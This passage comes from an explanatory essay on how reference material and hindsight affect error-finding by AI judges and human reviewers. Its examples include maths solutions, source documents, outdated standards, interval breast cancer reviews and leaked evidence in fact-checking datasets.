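| A correct solution | 63.6% | 43.7% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
| The faulty solution with corrections | 64.6% | 49.4% | 19.1% | 21.5% |

Giving GPT-4o the correct solution raised its score by 9 points on school problems but only 4 on the harder ones, where it still misplaced more than half of the errors. A correct solution often takes a different route from the faulty one. In one school problem, the faulty solution had six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the correct one took three steps without one. Almost every line differs between two such solutions, and the model has to work out which differences are mistakes.

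Missing knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B solved 92% of the school problems but located only 50% of the errors in other people's solutions to them. Qwen2.5-Math, a specialized math model, solved 87% of the harder problems and located 22% of the errors. Whether a model could solve a particular problem also barely predicted whether it would find the error. The correlation never exceeded 0.14, and in a statistical analysis of what predicted success at finding errors, solving the problem accounted for 1.1% of the total importance.

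This is compatible with the finding that reference answers help AI judges most on questions the judges can't answer themselves. Those judges only had to decide whether an answer was right. A judge can do that by comparing the answer's conclusion with the reference's, but the comparison doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

### Why a minimal correction marks the error

The corrected version raised GPT-4o's score on the harder problems by another 6 points. Srivatsa and colleagues attribute such gains to better alignment, because a corrected version that keeps the original method and order of steps is easier to compare with the original. That is surely part of the reason, but a version that changes only what is wrong also shows where the error is. The two texts first differ at the first mistake, so a reader who knows no mathematics could locate it by comparing them line by line. Similarly,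 a diff tool would find the `rstrip` line in a 300-line file if given a copy in which only that line had been fixed.

The evidence for alignment doesn't separate these explanations. In the statistical analysis, the best predictor of success, with 17.9% of the importance, was how closely the supplied solution resembled the faulty one before the first error. If the texts agree closely up to the error, they are easier to compare, but their first real difference is also more likely to be the error itself.

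Qwen2.5-Math's results favour the second explanation. On school problems, the part before the first error in its corrected versions matched the original as closely as in other models' versions (95.0 on a 100-point scale, against 94.8 to 96.2). But it often left the mistake in place and changed later steps to reach the right final answer. With these versions beside the original, it located 19.1% of the errors, about what guessing would achieve. The close match evidently didn't help when the first change was in the wrong place. This is only one model, though, and seeing a correct solution had also made it worse on the school problems, so it may be bad at comparing solutions.

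GPT-4o wrote the corrected versions itself, without being told where the errors were. Its extra 6 points therefore suggest that it could fix some mistakes whose position it couldn't name when asked directly. If an experimenter who knows the answer instead writes the correction and shows it to an evaluator, the experimenter also supplies the error's position.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by supplying a correct solution that follows the original method step by step but rewords every line. Its steps would line up just as well, but the first difference would no longer mark the error. Another control is a version with a harmless edit to a sound step, such as 3 × 2 in place of 2 × 3. If evaluators report an error there, they are responding to the edit and not to the mathematics. Srivatsa and colleagues ran neither control.

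Stronger models may gain little from a correct solution. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge 100 maths solutions, half of them wrong. An unnamed leading model judged 91 correctly when it compared them with its own solutions, 92 with correct solutions and 81 with incorrect ones. It could solve 93 of the 100 problems itself, so a correct solution rarely gave it new information. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, solved 65 of the problems. It judged 88 solutions correctly with its own solutions, 91 with correct ones and only 60 with incorrect ones. But with correct solutions, it placed the first error within one sentence of where people had marked it in only 57% of cases, down from 68%. There were only 50 wrong solutions, so that drop could be chance.

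### Knowing that there is an error but not where

A correct final answer reveals even less about where an error is than a full solution does. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 237 AI-written solutions to very hard physics questions, with and without also supplying the correct final answer. Each model had to decide whether each solution contained an error and name the first false step.

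Supplying the answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%, but the share of first errors they located exactly rose only from 26% to 38%. Exact location is a strict measure, since the physicists and the AI models that labelled the errors chose the same step only about half the time when both groups named a step.

Nearly all of the improvement in detection came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the models caught errors 30 percentage points more often. For 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, detection changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to 3). A program that only compared final answers would have scored 89%, more than the models averaged with the same help.

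In a follow-up test, the models first gave a verdict unaided and then saw the correct answer. After seeing it, they objected to 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but to only 18% of the solutions they had passed that combined a right answer with a false step. An experimenter who looked only at the first figure might conclude that the models had lacked some piece of physics. Yeadon and colleagues also asked the models to reconsider without showing them the answer. Compared with this second look, seeing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41 percentage points for false alarms on sound solutions, but also by 19 points for correct objections to right-answer solutions with a false step.

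The researchers then kept the solutions unchanged but replaced the answer they labeled correct. When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, seven models' error detection rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without help. The models approved the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false matching answer, compared with 2 when given the true one. Strong models were just as vulnerable. Anthropic's Fable 5, the most accurate of the eight without help, fell from catching 83% of these errors to 19% when given the false answer.

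In the opposite swap, the researchers gave a wrong answer as the correct one for a sound solution, and objections rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new objections, the model faulted a particular step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labellers had found nothing wrong. When the supplied answer implies an error, the model will apparently pick a step to fault even if the reasoning is sound, so a specific objection is no evidence of a real error.

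### Right and wrong source documents

Maths solutions leave little room for missing facts, because the problem usually supplies everything a good solver needs. Answers written from a document leave more. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied which document a judge saw while it looked for errors that people had marked in AI-written answers. As a sham, they used the source for a different question, similar in kind and length.

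| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The wrong source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The wrong source contained no evidence about the answer, yet it increased the number of errors the judge found by about half as much as the right source did. This happened because the judge flagged much more of the text when given the wrong source, and so caught more of the marked errors. The right source helped it find more errors while raising fewer false alarms on correct answers. The false alarms are so numerous partly because the researchers pooled everything the judge flagged across three runs.

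The difference between the right source's 32-point gain and the sham's 15-point gain can be credited to the facts in the source only if the right source also made the judge more suspicious. The drop in false alarms gives no reason to believe it did. The wrong source is also not a neutral sham, because a judge that checks an answer against an unrelated document will correctly find that the document doesn't support it. The documentation for ten unused Python functions in the earlier example is safer in this respect, since it gives a reviewer no reason to think the code is wrong.

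### Excerpts chosen without knowing the error

A full source makes the evaluator search, while an excerpt can give the error away. Kumar and colleagues tested a compromise on 166 answers. For every claim in an answer, they took the three sentences of the source that were closest to it. Together these made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors with the excerpts and 92.7% with the whole source, so it kept 98% of its hit rate. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. (The judge had also received the question and a list of requirements in these runs, and the list seems to be the main reason why false alarms were lower than before.)

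Choosing excerpts this way requires the answer and the source but no list of errors. The excerpts cover true and false claims alike, so they can't single out the false one. The same is true of the packets described earlier, which somebody puts together without knowing where the error is. The excerpts still save the evaluator some searching.

The method can fail if the source phrases the needed fact very differently from the claim. It would also be poor at exposing omissions, because an answer that leaves out a warning has no claim close to that warning.

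When the judge received the source without those closest sentences, it still found 87.0% of the errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled, presumably because it no longer saw the support for correct claims. Much of a source's value may therefore lie in confirming correct claims, which an experimenter can't observe by following up only missed errors.

Numbering the sentences of the source and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered the hit rate by only half a point. In a knowledge test, the citations would also show which supplied sentence the judge relied on.

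### Differences that are not errors

The source helped in only one direction when Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for false sentences in news summaries. They varied whether the judge saw the article, a correct summary written by a person, or both.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | False sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
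| The article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Giving the judge the article made it much better at telling false sentences from correct ones. All of the improvement came from wrongly flagging fewer correct sentences, as the judge also caught slightly fewer false ones than before. Adding the reference summary undid about three quarters of the improvement, even though the summary was correct and the judge still had the article.

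Kumar and colleagues blame the incomplete references described earlier, since a true sentence about something the reference summary omits looks unsupported to the judge. They also suspect that the judge compared the two short summaries because that was easier than searching the long article, but they did not test this.

This is the reverse of what happened with the minimally corrected maths solutions. Comparing a text with a reference draws attention to the differences between them. After a minimal correction those differences are the errors, but most differences between two independent summaries are not errors. Questions with a single right answer are closer to the maths case. The reference answer to these questions helped the judge even more than the background knowledge needed to work out the answer, with a balanced accuracy of 91.9% for the reference and 85.2% for the background knowledge.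 Adding the reference to the background knowledge raised accuracy by 5 points.

Most of these figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the automated matching of complaints to marked errors described earlier, which no person checked. When a second model repeated the matching on a sample from the news summaries, it accepted about 20 percentage points fewer complaints, both with and without the article. The hit rates may therefore be too high, but the comparison between conditions would still hold. False alarms on answers with no marked error need no matching, so the rise from 12.4 to 20.9 is the more reliable half of the result for the wrong source, although the two figures are based on different numbers of answers. The results for questions with a single answer don't depend on the matching either.

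The team also wrote down its predictions beforehand, in a private record that outsiders can't yet verify. It tested 81 of them, and 32 met its preset thresholds. It had expected the wrong source to leave the hit rate within 3 points of the rate without any source, and the excerpts to cause no more false alarms than the whole source. Both predictions failed, so the team proposed only after seeing the result that a wrong source makes the judge flag more readily. The predictions about the reference summary held, and two further runs with it gave nearly the same figures.

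### Texts that steer an evaluator away from the error

Correct material can also draw a judge's attention away from errors. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the English original alongside a translation, the share of professionally marked errors it found fell by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. They think the original made the judge focus on whether the meaning had carried over into German or Russian, which it reads less well than English.

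*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found a much larger effect with incomplete records. The judges checked answers that cited technical standards for the internet, some of which newer standards had replaced. They saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it listed those outdated standards as still in force.

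| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini could evidently work out from the documents that a standard was outdated, but the record stopped it from saying so. Removing the record would therefore produce a recovery. "In force" was false for these standards, but judges also caught fewer outdated standards when the line read only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms.

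The experiment is also a good model for building decoys. For each outdated citation, Shah and colleagues included the same answer dated to when the standard was still current. They also added a different standard that a newer document had amended but not replaced. A judge that objects to every old document would fail the first decoy, and one that objects whenever a newer document appears alongside an older one would fail the second. The researchers counted a catch only if the judge gave the standard's replacement as the reason.

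With the documents alone, the judges mostly distinguished replacements from amendments, but every amendment they wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the older standard. After the runs, the researchers noticed that they hadn't controlled for similarity between the abstracts. Among pairs with similar titles, the median similarity between the old and new abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for amendments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges may have recognised many replacements because the abstracts were similar, without checking whether the new standard served the same purpose as the old one. A fairer decoy would be an amendment whose abstract is as similar to the old one as a replacement's is.

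## Reviewing real missed errors once the truth is known

Shah and colleagues could build decoys because they chose the errors themselves. When a faulty file has already reached customers, there are no control conditions, and the usual way to investigate is to have someone who knows the error look at the work again. This person often concludes that the original evaluator should have caught the error. The best evidence on how far to trust that conclusion comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists have reviewed the same cancers with and without knowing the answer.

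### Reading the earlier mammograms again

*Interval cancers* are breast cancers found after a clear screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, describe how screening programmes classify them by reviewing the earlier mammogram. Often the cancer isn't visible there even in hindsight. Sometimes it shows "minimal signs", too subtle to justify calling the woman back. A cancer counts as "missed" if it was visible and the radiologist overlooked or misinterpreted it. In most of the studies they reviewed, 20–25% of interval cancers were classified as missed.

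In a *blinded review*, radiologists read the old mammograms mixed with normal ones. In an *informed review*, they also have the later images, which show where the tumour turned out to be. In some other reviews, they know only that every woman developed cancer, not where.

A Norwegian study, *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), compared these methods on 231 interval cancers. Six radiologists took part, and the study also included 373 normal cases and 117 cancers that screening had caught.

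| Review method | Interval cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Blinded, individual radiologists | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, pairs | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, individual radiologists | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

If the 83 cancers in the third row include all 46 in the first, then 45% of the cancers that counted as missed in the informed review did not count as missed when radiologists reviewed them without knowing the answer. The definition of a miss mattered even more. When at least four radiologists had to rate the mammogram "probably benign" or more suspicious, 17% of the cancers counted as missed. When the required rating was "probably malignant", only three (1.3%) did.

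The result of a review may even depend on whether the reviewers know it is taking place. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, mixed old mammograms into radiologists' daily work, at most one a day, with the identifying details changed. Of 21 interval cancers, 3 (14%) counted as missed. An earlier review of the same cancers had also mixed them with normal mammograms, but the radiologists knew it was a special exercise, and 6 of the 21 (29%) counted as missed. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

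A larger study, *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999), found a similar difference. Three groups of reviewers identified 12–15% of 59 interval cancers when the films were mixed with about seven times as many others, and 25–27% when they saw only interval cancers. In the second case, one group picked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right place. Reviewers who know that something is wrong will often find something to object to, like the AI models that faulted sound steps after seeing a false answer.

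In *Interval breast cancers in screening* (Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues, 2007), six radiologists read 20 interval cancers and 80 normal mammograms three times, with more information each time. The average share of cancers they called screening errors rose from 24% to 33% and then 42%. Some of the rise may come from seeing the images again, since the fully informed reading always came last. The radiologists also called 19% of the normal mammograms errors. If that figure comes from the blinded reading, they barely distinguished the cancers from the normal mammograms (d′ of about 0.2), so even the 24% may be weak evidence of which cancers a radiologist could have caught.

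### Why blinding is not enough

A blinded review can also produce a higher rate of missed cancers than an informed one. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists reviewed earlier examinations of 110 women with cancer, most of whose tumours were found at the next screening. In the blinded review, 37% of the examinations counted as missed cancers, compared with 16% in the informed review.

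The two reviews used different standards. In the blinded review, two radiologists only had to rate a finding "probably benign" or more suspicious, while the informed review required an obvious finding at the tumour site. By the blinded standard, they also flagged 48% of the examinations of women whose next screening was clear. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists because a mark anywhere counted in these women, but it shows how low the standard was. A blinded review needs a false alarm rate, just as an experiment does.

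Reviewers can also read the earlier images first to limit hindsight. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists examined the screening images of 429 interval cancers before opening the later ones. They classed 13% as missed and 26% as showing minimal signs, and found no visible cancer in the other 61%. But they knew that every woman had developed cancer, and Lång and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of misses.

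In a newer review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists had the later images, the tumour site and the pathology reports. They classed 8 of 46 interval cancers, or 17%, as missed. The women, the type of imaging and the definitions all differed from Lång's, so the small difference from Lång's 13% doesn't show that reading the earlier images first is useless. A direct test would have the same radiologists record a verdict before opening the later images and again afterwards.

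Sometimes the original radiologists had not overlooked anything. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed Swiss mammograms without knowing where the tumours were. They judged that 37 of 119 interval cancers had warranted further investigation and called them "potentially missed". Yet the screening programme had already investigated 15 of these 37 women at the time, some of them with a biopsy, without finding cancer. Somebody had noticed a reason for concern in those cases, so it would be wrong to ask why the radiologist saw nothing.

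### How the answer changes what reviewers see

In an informed review, the reviewer also learns where to look. *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016) studied this with 12 radiologists and 40 chest images, half of them normal. At the first reading, the radiologists learned only that the patients had a persistent cough. Two weeks later, they read the same images again without knowing they were the same. Before this second reading, the researchers told them that every patient had later been diagnosed with lung cancer, and named the lobe where the tumour had appeared.

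The radiologists located more of the real nodules at the second reading. They also raised more false alarms inside the named lobe and fewer outside it, and they became no better at telling which patients had a nodule. The hint seems mainly to have made them more suspicious of that lobe. Nobody read the images twice without the hint, so practice may explain some of the change, but it's hard to see why practice would increase false alarms only in that lobe.

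Knowing the answer can affect perception as well as judgement. In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, Schill, Gray and Brady (2023) asked radiologists whether the abnormality in each mammogram was a mass or a calcium deposit. When the images were heavily degraded, the radiologists scored 0.60 if they had first seen the clear version and 0.55 if they hadn't, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The effect is small, but it suggests that a reviewer who has seen the later image can sincerely report seeing a tumour in the old one that would otherwise have been harder to see.

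People also underestimate this effect on themselves. Schill and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched blurred pictures of celebrities gradually become clear. Once they knew who each celebrity was, they thought they had recognised the face at a blurrier stage than they really had. A reviewer who is confident that "anyone would have spotted this" may be mistaken in the same way.

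### Judging the evaluator by the outcome

Hindsight also affects how doctors judge written cases, which are closer to text evaluation than X-rays are. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024), 191 Dutch doctors rated the care described in four cases. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell a doctor that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome.

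For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% of the doctors who knew no outcome considered the care adequate, compared with 88% of those who knew of a good outcome and 44% of those who knew of a bad one. Doctors who knew of the bad outcome put its probability at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those who knew no outcome. The care was identical, so about half of the doctors who would have considered it adequate must have judged it differently because they knew of the bad outcome.

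Knowing the outcome made no significant difference to doctors' judgments in a headache case where the care had been excellent, but it had a large effect in an injury case with below-average care. There, 31% of doctors considered the care adequate when they weren't told the outcome, compared with 9% when they were told it was bad. Missed errors that lead to a review are probably more like the abdominal pain or injury cases, since the evaluator did something that a reasonable person could criticise.

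Knowing the outcome also influences reviewers who look for a cause. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of thinking errors, such as sticking to a first impression. The physicians found an average of 3.45 of these errors in a case when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was right. They also couldn't agree on which errors were present, with agreement on individual errors never exceeding 0.044, where 1 would be perfect.

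This weakens the finding, mentioned earlier, that only about 3% of 100 diagnostic errors came from missing knowledge. If reviewers see faulty reasoning wherever the outcome was bad, they will tend to blame reasoning even when the doctor lacked a fact. Zwaan's physicians could choose only from a list of thinking errors, so the study doesn't show how often reviewers make that mistake. But a reviewer's opinion that carelessness caused an error is weak evidence against a knowledge gap.

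### A blinded review of code or prose

Suppose the `rstrip` line has reached customers, and one complains that "report.txt" has turned into "repor". The company shows a senior developer the complaint and the faulty line, and asks whether the original reviewer should have caught the error. The developer will probably say yes. This is an informed review, so it shows only that the error is easy to recognise for someone who knows where it is and what it does.

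For a blinded review, the company could put the original file back into the ordinary review queue, among similar files without known errors, and give it to reviewers who haven't heard of the complaint. If 15% of them catch the error, most colleagues would have missed it too, whereas a 90% catch rate would suggest that something about the original reviewer or that day needs explaining. The company couldn't tell from either result whether those who missed the error didn't know the rule or failed to think of it, so it would still have to give some of them the documentation and others sham documentation.

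The original reviewer has heard about the error by then, so it is too late to quiz them, but an old quiz result or their earlier comments on similar code could help show whether they knew the missing fact.

Fresh copies of an AI evaluator make good blinded reviewers if they see the work exactly as it was and nothing in the prompt mentions an error. Lång and colleagues suggest a similar use of AI for interval cancers, because it can rate the earlier image without knowing the outcome. The system they tested gave its highest risk score to a third of the cancers and to about a tenth of ordinary screening examinations. But its score doesn't show what a human would have noticed. The radiologists had judged 47 of the 143 cancers with the top score invisible on the earlier image.

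### Evidence written after the error came to light

Reviews of false claims in text are also difficult because the evidence that exposes an error may not have existed when the evaluator approved the claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examined datasets that researchers use to train and test automatic fact-checkers. One of them, MultiFC, takes claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged and pairs them with evidence from Google searches.

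One claim was that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group. The evidence included a Pinterest post that began by calling the story "fake news". An evaluator who believed the claim would presumably reject it after reading this, and an experimenter would record a recovery. But the post only repeats a verdict that someone else reached after checking the claim. A person who read the story when it first appeared could not have found that post.

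Glockner and colleagues call such material *leaked evidence*. They used web addresses and telltale phrases to detect it, and found it for 70% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. When they checked samples by hand, 97 of 100 flagged claims had leaked evidence, as did 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These results imply that about 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence.

The leaks greatly affected automatic fact-checkers. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the verdict from the search results alone. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it was right 59% of the time when the researchers had found leaked evidence and 23% when they hadn't. A model that can predict the verdict without the claim has learned to recognise the signs of a debunking. Claims with and without leaks may differ in other ways, but the gap remained when the researchers compared leaked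 and unleaked evidence for the same claims.

The remedy is to limit the evidence by date. Glockner and colleagues propose excluding information that appeared only after fact-checkers verified the claim. To explain a particular missed error, an experimenter should use the date the evaluator approved the work as the cutoff, which may be earlier. In code review, if a reviewer approved the `rstrip` line before the Python documentation included the warning that the argument is not a suffix, the experimenter should supply the old entry without it.

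A date limit also prevents mistakes in the other direction. In their second sample, the researchers found five claims that were false at first but later came true. An evaluator who rightly rejected one of these claims would look wrong if judged by today's evidence.

To apply the limit, the experimenter needs archived copies of web pages, because pages can change after their publication date. An AI evaluator may have learned about the debunking in training. If so, old documents alone won't recreate the original situation, and the experimenter would need a model whose training data ends before the debunking.

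Removing later material may leave little to supply. Of the 100 claims that the automatic method hadn't flagged, only 15 had refuting evidence that didn't depend on a later fact-check. One false claim in the paper said that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers looked into it, nobody had any reason to write that the vaccines would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it relied on a false assumption about an ingredient that comes from sharks.

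Fact-checkers often have to refute a false claim without evidence that contradicts it directly. Of 75 false claims that Glockner's team traced, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with such evidence. For 49, they had to find where the claim came from and show that its source was unreliable or didn't support it. An evaluator who accepted one of these 49 claims may have had a knowledge gap that no single document available at the time would have filled. Training in how to trace a claim might then help more than a better search tool.

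### How images differ from text

The figures from mammography don't apply to code or prose. A tumour grows, so it may have been invisible at screening, but the first evaluator could read every word of a false sentence. With text, the uncertainty is about what the evaluator knew and could have looked up.

Finding a tumour also differs from recognising a false statement. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, in which the radiologist doesn't notice the tumour, from misinterpretation, in which they notice it but don't consider it suspicious enough. Pointing to the right spot can fully correct a misperception. It helps much less when someone has read that both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics and doesn't know that one was in chemistry, because they have already seen the sentence. They need either the fact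 or a reason to look it up.

Telling reviewers only where an error is may therefore inflate the apparent number of catchable errors less in text than in images. But reviewers of text usually also see the correct answer, and someone who has just read that the 1911 prize was in chemistry can easily forget that the original evaluator may never have known it.
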